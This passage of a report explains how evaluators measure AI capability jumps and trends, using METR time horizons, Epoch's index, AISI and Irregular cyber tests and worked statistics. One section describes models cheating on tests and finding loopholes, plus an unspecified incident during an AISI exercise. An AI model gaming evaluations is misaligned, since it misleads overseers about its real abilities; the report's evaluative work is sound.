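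The humans in METR's tests are skilled but new to the task. An employee who knows the project would often be much faster, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. METR's tasks are also neater than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, and they rarely depend on other people. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

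Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. AISI's and METR's horizons are therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would guide someone through dangerous biology, and evaluators have to test that separately.

### Combining many benchmarks

Timing people is slow and expensive, and it's hard to do for tasks that take weeks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a scale that needs no human times. The researchers came from Epoch and from Google DeepMind, which funded the work. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

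score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. To estimate C and D from benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had a computer find the values that reproduced them most closely.

The method works because some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but the scores of models released between them show how much harder the new benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which provide too little overlap.

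The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. For example, adding the same number to every C and D changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The formula also explains why the same jump in capability can look small on one benchmark and large on another. GPT-5's capability is 1.05 higher than GPT-4's. On WinoGrande, the formula predicts a score of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, it predicts 12% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-5.

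Ho and colleagues then checked their scale against METR's. They used about 60% of the models that had both measurements to find a conversion and tested it on the other 40%. The result, in minutes, was

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The two scales agreed well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data. The conversion gives GPT-4 a horizon of just under four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours, close to what METR measured. This is fairly good evidence that the two methods measure the same thing, but both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so they could miss the same abilities.

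### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for a public index that it keeps up to date. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gap should represent the same gain anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Epoch AI published these values from data of 1 September 2026:

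| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

GPT-5 is about 24 points above GPT-4 on the index. At five points per doubling, that makes GPT-5's time horizon about 27 times as long as GPT-4's, very close to the 26 times that METR found on its first suite. But GPT-4's interval is wide, and its two ends give ratios of 16 and 57. The index is no more precise than the time horizon for comparing models this far apart.

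Mythos Preview has no score in the September data. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a web page titled *Epoch AI*. A company can use such a version to place an unreleased model on the scale. Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones, because few links connect the internal results to the public ones, and an error in those links would shift all the internal scores together.

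The autumn models raised the top score on the public index by a few points. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 on 23 October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 joint first. A model's score can change in this way because Epoch fits all the models together, so new results for one can affect the others. Differences of a point or two shouldn't carry much weight. By November the two leaders were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

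### What a single number hides

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are four points apart in Lee's figures, which is less than one doubling of the time horizon by Epoch's early rule of thumb. Yet Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range and Sol never did. Both results can be right, because the general index averages over many skills and Epoch leaves many of its cyber benchmarks out of it, so a large gain in hacking ability could barely change the index. An evaluator who relied on the general index alone would have missed the change that mattered most for safety.

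Epoch partly addresses this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The indices share the general scale, so 170 in mathematics means that Astra does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern among earlier models. Some Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark but fell short on one that used images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

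The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can train their models to do well on particular tests, and they may publish only flattering results. Epoch counters the selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same.

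Neither scale shows directly whether a model can do someone's job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the next versions of both, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

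## Checking whether a jump is real and how large it is

A new model may score far above the old one because it is more capable, or because the testers gave it a bigger computing budget or better tools. It may also have seen the problems in training or cheated, or a mistake in the set-up may have made the test easier. Some of the gap may just be luck. Evaluators have to check the explanations other than capability before they revise an estimate. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 are a good worked example because AISI published its budgets and numbers of attempts and soon tested a later version of the same model.

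### Rerunning the old model

A comparison is fair only if both models take the same test under the same conditions, which often means running the old model again. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished in ten attempts with the same budget.

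Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none of ten, but this difference could be due to chance. If the two models were equally good and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. Ten failures also don't show that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the task, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

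The number of completed steps is more informative, because it draws on every attempt. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But the six-step gap doesn't measure the size of the jump very well, because a model that gets past one difficult step may then complete several easy ones.

The later checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts, which helps to rule out luck. Across both checkpoints, Mythos Preview succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, against 0 of 10 for Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, all nine successes would come from Mythos Preview only about 1% of the time.

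The later checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the first checkpoint had failed. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, but the first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. Its runs therefore gave little evidence of its skill with the industrial part, and AISI warned against concluding from the failure that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking such equipment.

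AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new release, since a later version of the same model can also change the estimate. An evaluator therefore has to record which checkpoint produced each score. METR, for example, labels its result "Claude Mythos Preview (early)".

Scores from different reports are harder to compare. Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises appears as 73% in some places and 68.6% in others. The 73% is from AISI's April report, which averaged five attempts per task with up to 50 million tokens each. It isn't clear why the other figure is lower. AISI may have rerun the model, changed some tasks or used another checkpoint.

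Chance alone could also explain a four-point difference in the expert score. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's suite has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. If the tiers are about the same size, the expert score comes from roughly 120 attempts, and repeating the test with the same model and setup could easily change the score by that much.

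Neither figure can safely be compared with another model's score from a different report, because a difference of 4.4 points can reverse a close ranking. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 narrowly beat Mythos Preview on these expert tasks. It seems safe to say that both models did well on tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

### Equal budgets and equal tools

Models usually get further on a long task when they can use more tokens, so a new model tested with a bigger budget may seem to show a jump in capability when there isn't one. To account for this, AISI plotted completed steps against tokens used, which lets readers compare two models at any budget both reached.

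Token budgets differed between models. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Some slightly older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, had only five attempts that long. Attempts by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped at 10 million tokens. A fair comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-4o therefore uses their scores at 10 million tokens, because part of the gap between their final scores would come from the tenfold difference in budget.

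Even in a fair comparison, the measured size of a jump depends on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve beyond that. Because extra tokens help recent models most, there may be no single correct size for the jump, and results across a range of budgets are more useful than one figure.

The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts on different models. The Decoder reported that in AISI's tests of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Comparing models at equal tokens suits an evaluator who wants to know how much better one model is than another. Someone estimating what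 a criminal with a few hundred dollars could do should compare models at equal cost and allow for repeated attempts.

Evaluators face a similar choice about tools. If both models use the same simple tools, any difference in their scores is more likely to come from the models. But tools that suit one model may hold another back, as METR found when it switched to Inspect. Where time allows, an evaluator can run both models with the same basic tools, then run each again with the best tools available for it. The first comparison measures the change in the model, and the second is a better guide to what a determined user could now do.

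### Fresh problems

Tests that leak into training data tend to exaggerate jumps, because the newer model's data usually runs to a later date and so contains more discussion of the tests. For instance, AISI described the test The Last Ones in a public paper, which could be in the training data of any model trained since.

The usual remedy is to write new problems. According to the security firm Penligent, OpenAI did so after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months.

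The other 61 points may have come from memory, or the recent flaws may be harder to exploit than the old ones. An evaluator can separate the two explanations by running the older model, Sol, on both versions. If Sol's score also falls sharply on the new version, the new problems are probably harder. If Sol's score hardly changes, Astra probably had an unfair advantage on the old version. Either way, the rebuilt test is useful because Astra's score on it can still rise.

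On ExploitGym, a harder test from the same group, Penligent reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol. The gain looks real, but it is far smaller than some other results for the same two models would suggest.

The best fresh problems are ones that nobody has solved, because the model can't have memorised a solution that was never published. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra discovered and exploited several previously unknown flaws in current products, including a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Sol had not identified these flaws. Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections, so the browser flaw alone would not have allowed a complete attack on an ordinary user. That makes the discovery less dangerous, but it doesn't make memorisation any more likely.

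### Cheating and faulty set-ups

METR's search for cheating matters especially when measuring a jump, because a more capable model may also be better at finding loopholes. If it is, the raw scores will exaggerate its lead. An evaluator can calculate the gap with and without the suspicious runs. If most of the gap disappears without them, most of the measured jump came from cheating.

Hacking tests are especially hard to police because the task itself involves breaking rules. In one exercise, which covered seven models and 122 runs, AISI enabled internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI later named internet access as one of two features of the set-up central to an incident during the exercise. Cutting off access would have been safer but would have made the test less realistic. When a model has internet access, a success is weak evidence of capability until someone has read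 how the model achieved it.

Set-up faults can also lower scores. A broken task or a crashed server looks like a failure by the model unless someone checks. A comparison depends most on whether the fault affected both models. A fault that helped both equally may leave the gap between them about right but make both look more dangerous than they are. A fault that affected only the new model could produce a jump that isn't real.

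### Other developers and other tests

If one company's model suddenly does well on one evaluator's tests, the cause could be peculiar to that company, such as training material that happened to resemble the tests. That explanation seemed less likely for Mythos Preview within weeks, when GPT-5.5, which came from another company's separate training programme, matched Mythos Preview's early checkpoint on The Last Ones.

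AISI took GPT-5.5's result as a sign of a broader trend. According to The Decoder, AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. That would explain why two companies reached this level at nearly the same time.

But GPT-5.5 took the same AISI tests as Mythos Preview, so agreement between their results can't reveal a fault in the tests. If The Last Ones is unrealistically easy, it is easy for both models. AISI listed reasons to think it is. The simulated network had no active defenders and little defensive software, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

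A different suite from a different evaluator is a better check on the tests themselves. METR's software tasks are the natural choice for Mythos Preview, because METR works independently of AISI and most of its tasks don't involve hacking. METR found a very long time horizon but could not say how long, because few of its tasks were hard enough for the model.

### When the test runs out

A test has a ceiling, above which models solve nearly everything and evaluators can no longer tell them apart. Models have reached the ceiling of hacking tests quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Models took a little longer to reach the ceiling of The Last Ones, but by July, three months after Mythos Preview first finished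 it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of it.

AISI hit the same problem in the spring with its suite of shorter hacking exercises. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even under AISI's low token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. To estimate a model's time horizon, evaluators need tasks long enough for it to start failing, and AISI had none.

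A rough calculation shows how little six successes can establish. Suppose a model can reliably solve 61% of all the ten-hour hacking tasks that AISI might have written, and can't solve the rest. It would still solve all six in a random sample about 5% of the time, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. Six out of six is therefore compatible with a true success rate p of anywhere from about 61% to nearly 100%. The curve used for time horizons turns a success rate p on tasks of length t into an 80% horizon:

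h₈₀ = t × 2^((ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln 4)/β)

If t is ten hours and the slope β is 0.6, a success rate of 61% gives an 80% horizon of about 3.4 hours. A success rate of 97% gives about 112 hours, more than thirty times as long. Results on shorter tasks would narrow this range somewhat, but they provide little evidence about where the model starts to fail. This is why AISI's estimates for the two models have very large upper error bars.

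METR's suite has more long tasks, but METR could still only estimate that Mythos Preview's time horizon at 50% success was "at least 16 hours". The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The lower end of that interval is below METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours, so the interval alone doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was the better model. It probably was, since both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that METR timed badly would distort both estimates similarly. Comparing the two models task by task would be more precise than comparing their intervals. But the size of the jump remains very uncertain. Mythos Preview was less than half a doubling ahead of Opus 4.6 if its true horizon was 16 hours, and more than two doublings ahead if it was 55 hours.

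There was good evidence from several sources that Mythos Preview was more capable than its predecessors, but the evidence of how much more capable was poor because the tests were no longer hard enough to measure the difference. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models, and it began building harder ones.

### Irregular's harder tests

In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, a model must achieve a goal, such as gaining a certain kind of access, against current off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody has planted a weakness or worked out a solution in advance. A model is therefore unlikely to run out of hard problems, but some of the challenges may be impossible.

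GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so Astra solved at least 52 that Sol didn't. Both models attempted the same version of the suite, which matters because real products change as their makers repair them. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it is a more plausible explanation for the three successes on The Last Ones.

Irregular also ran two other suites. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack in several stages and recover when a stage fails. The Atomic Challenges are shorter tasks, each testing a single skill. These are the success rates on all three suites:

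| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 15% | 38% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

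Oddly, the table shows that both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and its predictions evidently don't match how difficult the challenges were for the models. Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels, so it would be wrong to describe Astra as having "moved up from Easy to Hard". The exception is the Elite level, where neither model solved any challenges.

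Which benchmark shows the larger jump depends on whether the jump is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Astra scored 23 percentage points higher than Sol on FrontierCyber, or about 2.5 times as high. On CyScenarioBench it scored 32 points higher, or about 2.2 times as high.

Odds are a better measure here. A score of 59% means 59 successes for every 41 failures, so the odds are about 1.44. In terms of odds, Ho and colleagues' formula (with capability C, difficulty D and slope α) becomes

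score/(1 − score) = e^(α(C − D))

Dividing the new model's odds by the old model's gives

e^(α(C₂ − C₁))

where C₁ and C₂ are the capabilities of the old and new models. The difficulty has dropped out. If two benchmarks have about the same slope, the same gain in capability should multiply the odds by about the same factor on both, even if one benchmark is much harder. On FrontierCyber the odds rose by a factor of 3.5, and on CyScenarioBench by a factor of 3.9. The two suites agree much better than the percentages suggest, although nobody has shown that their slopes are equal.

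Odds don't help when the new model scores 100%, because the formula then gives an infinite gain. Two of the three Atomic skills are at or near their ceiling, and the rise from 94% to 100% in network attack could reflect a small improvement or an enormous one. Evasion is more informative because both models scored about half, well below the ceiling, and Astra was hardly any better. The jump was large in some hacking skills and close to zero in at least one.

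Irregular also counted the tasks Astra solved at least once, which were 9 of the 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios and 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges. An attacker who can keep trying may care more about this count than about the average success rate. But the count rises with the number of attempts, so comparing models this way is fair only if they had the same number of attempts.

At the same assumed price per token, successful runs were also substantially cheaper with Astra than with Sol.

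### Zero Energy

AISI responded to the ceiling by spending five months building a new cyber range, Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin reported. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for a model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

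The task had no planted path, so nobody could be certain that a way in existed. If every model had failed, AISI would have learned little, because the task might have been impossible. One model's success showed that it was possible, so AISI could also learn from the other models' failures.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol on none. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving out an interrupted run is reasonable as long as the interruption had nothing to do with how the model was doing. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's success rate would still have been 92%.

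Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. It was too hard for Sol and too easy for both Astra models, with no results in between, so AISI can't tell from the success rates whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, or how much harder a network either model could handle.

The time and cost of each attempt still differ, however:

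| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as the older model, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The cost fell by nearly the same factor as the time, which suggests that the newer model needed less work to get in and wasn't just running on faster computers, unless OpenAI also changed its prices. Even when every model passes, an evaluator can learn something from how much work each one needed.

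AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before. This is evidence that the improvement went beyond doing the same things more reliably.

The task was easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching the network. The typical successful attack lasted 15 hours or more, which would have given a real security team time to notice it, but nobody knows how often the models would have succeeded against one.

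The third condition was a set-up error that gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. If Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded, so the evidence for a jump between them still holds. But the error weakens the claim that either Astra model could have broken in from the intended starting point. Running the models again with the error corrected would test that claim.

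OpenAI was assessing whether the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. A model has "Critical" hacking capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at "High". Before Astra's release, it said early results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical".

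Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI said its results supported the "Critical" rating. Both can be right, because Irregular's finding bears mostly on the first definition and AISI's on the second, and a model needs to meet only one. A company network may well be easier to break into than a single product that experts have spent years securing, because the network offers many possible ways in and an attacker needs only one.

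The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The comparison with Sol supports "step change" in the sense of a jump from one model to the next, but Zero Energy alone can't show a departure from the trend.

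## Revising the estimated rate of progress

A confirmed jump shows that one model is better than its predecessor. To judge whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, evaluators have to compare the new model with a trend fitted to many earlier ones. A single surprising model can change that trend quite a lot, and evaluators then have to decide how much to trust the change.

### Fitting the trend

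METR and AISI both assume that the time horizon h of the best models grows exponentially. With t as the release date in months, the trend is

log₂ h = a + b·t

Taking the logarithm turns steady doubling into a straight line, where a sets the height of the line and b is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time is 1/b months, so if b is 0.25, the time horizon doubles every four months. The usual way to choose a and b is least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. Both evaluators fit the trend only to models that were among the best when they came out.

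METR also fitted other curves to its data on models from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fit much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. METR rejected the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements would lead to very different predictions of where the curve flattens. AISI also uses an exponential, but calls it an imperfect model and not a prediction.

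### How far one model moves the line

In an invented example, seven models are released three months apart, from month 0 to month 18, and their time horizons all lie exactly on a trend with a doubling time of 4.7 months. An eighth model, released in month 21, has a time horizon 1.5 doublings above the trend, or about 2.8 times the expected length.

With least squares, the new point changes the slope by

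change in b = r(t₈ − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where r is the size of the surprise in doublings, t₈ is the date of the eighth model and t̄ is the average date of all eight. The average is 10.5 months, so the eighth model is 10.5 months from it. The squared distances of all eight add up to 378. The slope therefore rises by 1.5 × 10.5 / 378, or about 0.042. It was 1/4.7, or about 0.213, and it becomes about 0.254. The refitted doubling time is 1/0.254, which is about 3.9 months.

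One model out of eight has shortened the estimated doubling time by about a sixth. It had so much influence because it came last, and a model at the end of the line affects the slope most. If the fourth model had been the surprising one, the doubling time would have increased slightly, to 4.8 months, because the fourth model comes just before the average date and raises the early part of the line. The newest model always has this influence, and it is usually the one evaluators have measured least well.

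The refitted line doesn't describe the eighth model very well either. It passes almost 0.9 doublings below that model's surprising result because it is also fitted to the other seven models, whose results showed no sign of a jump.

### A one-off rise or a faster trend

A model could score above the trend line for several reasons, each with different implications for later models. If the tests overstated the eighth model's capability, the ninth will probably fall back to the old line. If capability made a one-off jump, later models will follow a line parallel to the old one but 1.5 doublings higher. If a faster trend has begun, capability will rise more steeply from the eighth model onward.

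For a ninth model in month 24, the refitted line predicts a time horizon 0.75 doublings above the old line. This prediction is 0.75 doublings too high if the eighth result was a fluke, 0.75 too low if it reflected a one-off rise, and about 1.4 too low if a faster trend has begun with twice the old slope.

Evaluators can use results from later models to distinguish a one-off rise from a faster trend. Suppose an evaluator has ruled out a fluke and assigns an 80% chance to a one-off rise and 20% to a faster trend. Each explanation predicts a trend line starting from the eighth model, and the faster trend's line has twice the slope. Models' results are normally distributed around the true line with a standard deviation s of 0.5 doublings, and their deviations are independent of each other.

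Now suppose the ninth model lands exactly on the faster line. The odds of the faster trend change by

new odds = old odds × exp(d²/2s²)

where d is the gap between the two lines at that date. After three months the gap is 3/4.7, or about 0.64 doublings, and the odds multiply by about 2.26. They were 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and become about 0.56, which is a probability of 36%. The tenth model also lands exactly on the faster line. The gap is now about 1.28 doublings, and because the formula squares it, the odds multiply by about 26. They reach about 14.7, or 94%.

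The question remains largely open after the ninth model and is nearly settled after the tenth. If both had fallen on the slower line, the probability would have dropped to 10% after the ninth and to less than 1% after the tenth.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and keeps the ninth and tenth models on the faster line:

| Assumption | After the ninth model | After the tenth |
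|---|---|---|
| As above | 36% | 94% |
| Starting probability of 50% | 69% | 98% |
| Scatter of 1 doubling | 23% | 41% |
| Starting height of both lines unknown | 27% | 56% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because it assumes that the eighth model's measured horizon has the same scatter as the others. In the basic case, the evaluator treats that measurement as the exact starting point of both lines. With the scatter included, the probability reaches 94% only after an eleventh model on the faster line.

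The real scatter may well be larger than half a doubling. METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, is 2.7 doublings wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings. But the calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent, and they aren't, because badly timed tasks distort neighbouring models' results in the same direction.

### AISI's revisions

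In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its hacking exercises was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, appeared. The horizon would become almost three times as long in a year at the earlier rate and almost six times as long at the revised rate.

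A trend fitted to so few models could depend on one of them. AISI's February trend didn't have this weakness. When AISI left out each model in turn and refitted the trend, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the invented case, the same check on all eight models gives a range of 3.7 to 4.7 months. The 4.7-month figure comes from leaving out the eighth model, which shows that this model accounts for the whole change. The check can't detect errors that affect every model, such as mistaken estimates of how long the hardest tasks take people.

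Other estimates were broadly similar. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, timed ten security professionals and found that the time horizon for offensive hacking had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's published 80% time horizons for software tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above AISI's two earlier trends, which had doubling times of 8 months and 4.7 months. AISI did not publish a third doubling time. It wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

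That was the right call. The two models, released in the same month, are better evidence of a higher level together than either would be alone, but they provide almost no information about the slope after that month. In the invented case, this would be like having two measurements of the eighth model and none of the ninth. Both models also solved almost all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could not tell how far above the line they were.

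A single new model can have little effect on the estimated rate of progress. AISI reports in a footnote that including Mythos Preview in METR's data shortened the doubling time on software tasks only from 4.2 to 4 months.

By July, AISI was describing the two April results as some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. Jumps of that size don't establish whether the rate of progress has changed. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy. Because this was a harder task, their success makes it much less likely that the April results were a fluke. But AISI calculates time horizons only from its shorter exercises, so a result on a cyber range can't be added as the ninth point on the time-horizon trend line.

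### METR's revisions

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* gave new figures alongside the old ones:

| Models included | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR did not rerun the pre-2023 models and used their old estimates in both columns.

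In both columns, the doubling time falls as the starting date moves later, as it would if the trend had become steeper. A 196-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and an 89-day one by about 17. But a later starting date leaves fewer models to fit, and people who choose the date after seeing the data can pick the one that makes the recent trend look steepest.

METR's estimated doubling time also fell because METR changed its tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time from 2023 onward by about a fifth.

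The new figure of 131 days is inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is weak evidence that the two estimates agree, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in the two suites are the same. METR concluded that the new suite probably follows a slightly different trend.

On 20 November 2026, METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research and reported that these abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

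METR's doubling times are more trustworthy than its time horizons for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

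The contrast follows from the trend formula. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, so log₂ h rises by the same amount for every model, which changes a but not b.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change b. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this. Their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical expert. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. METR is concerned that the lengths of long tasks are overestimated, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

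### Anthropic's analysis of its own slope

Anthropic checked whether progress had accelerated before it announced Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, it plotted its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index against release dates, using only the best configuration of each model and leaving out any model that didn't beat the company's previous record. It then fitted two straight lines, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means progress was twice as fast after the breakpoint.

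Anthropic tried placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio of the slope after the breakpoint to the slope before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6.

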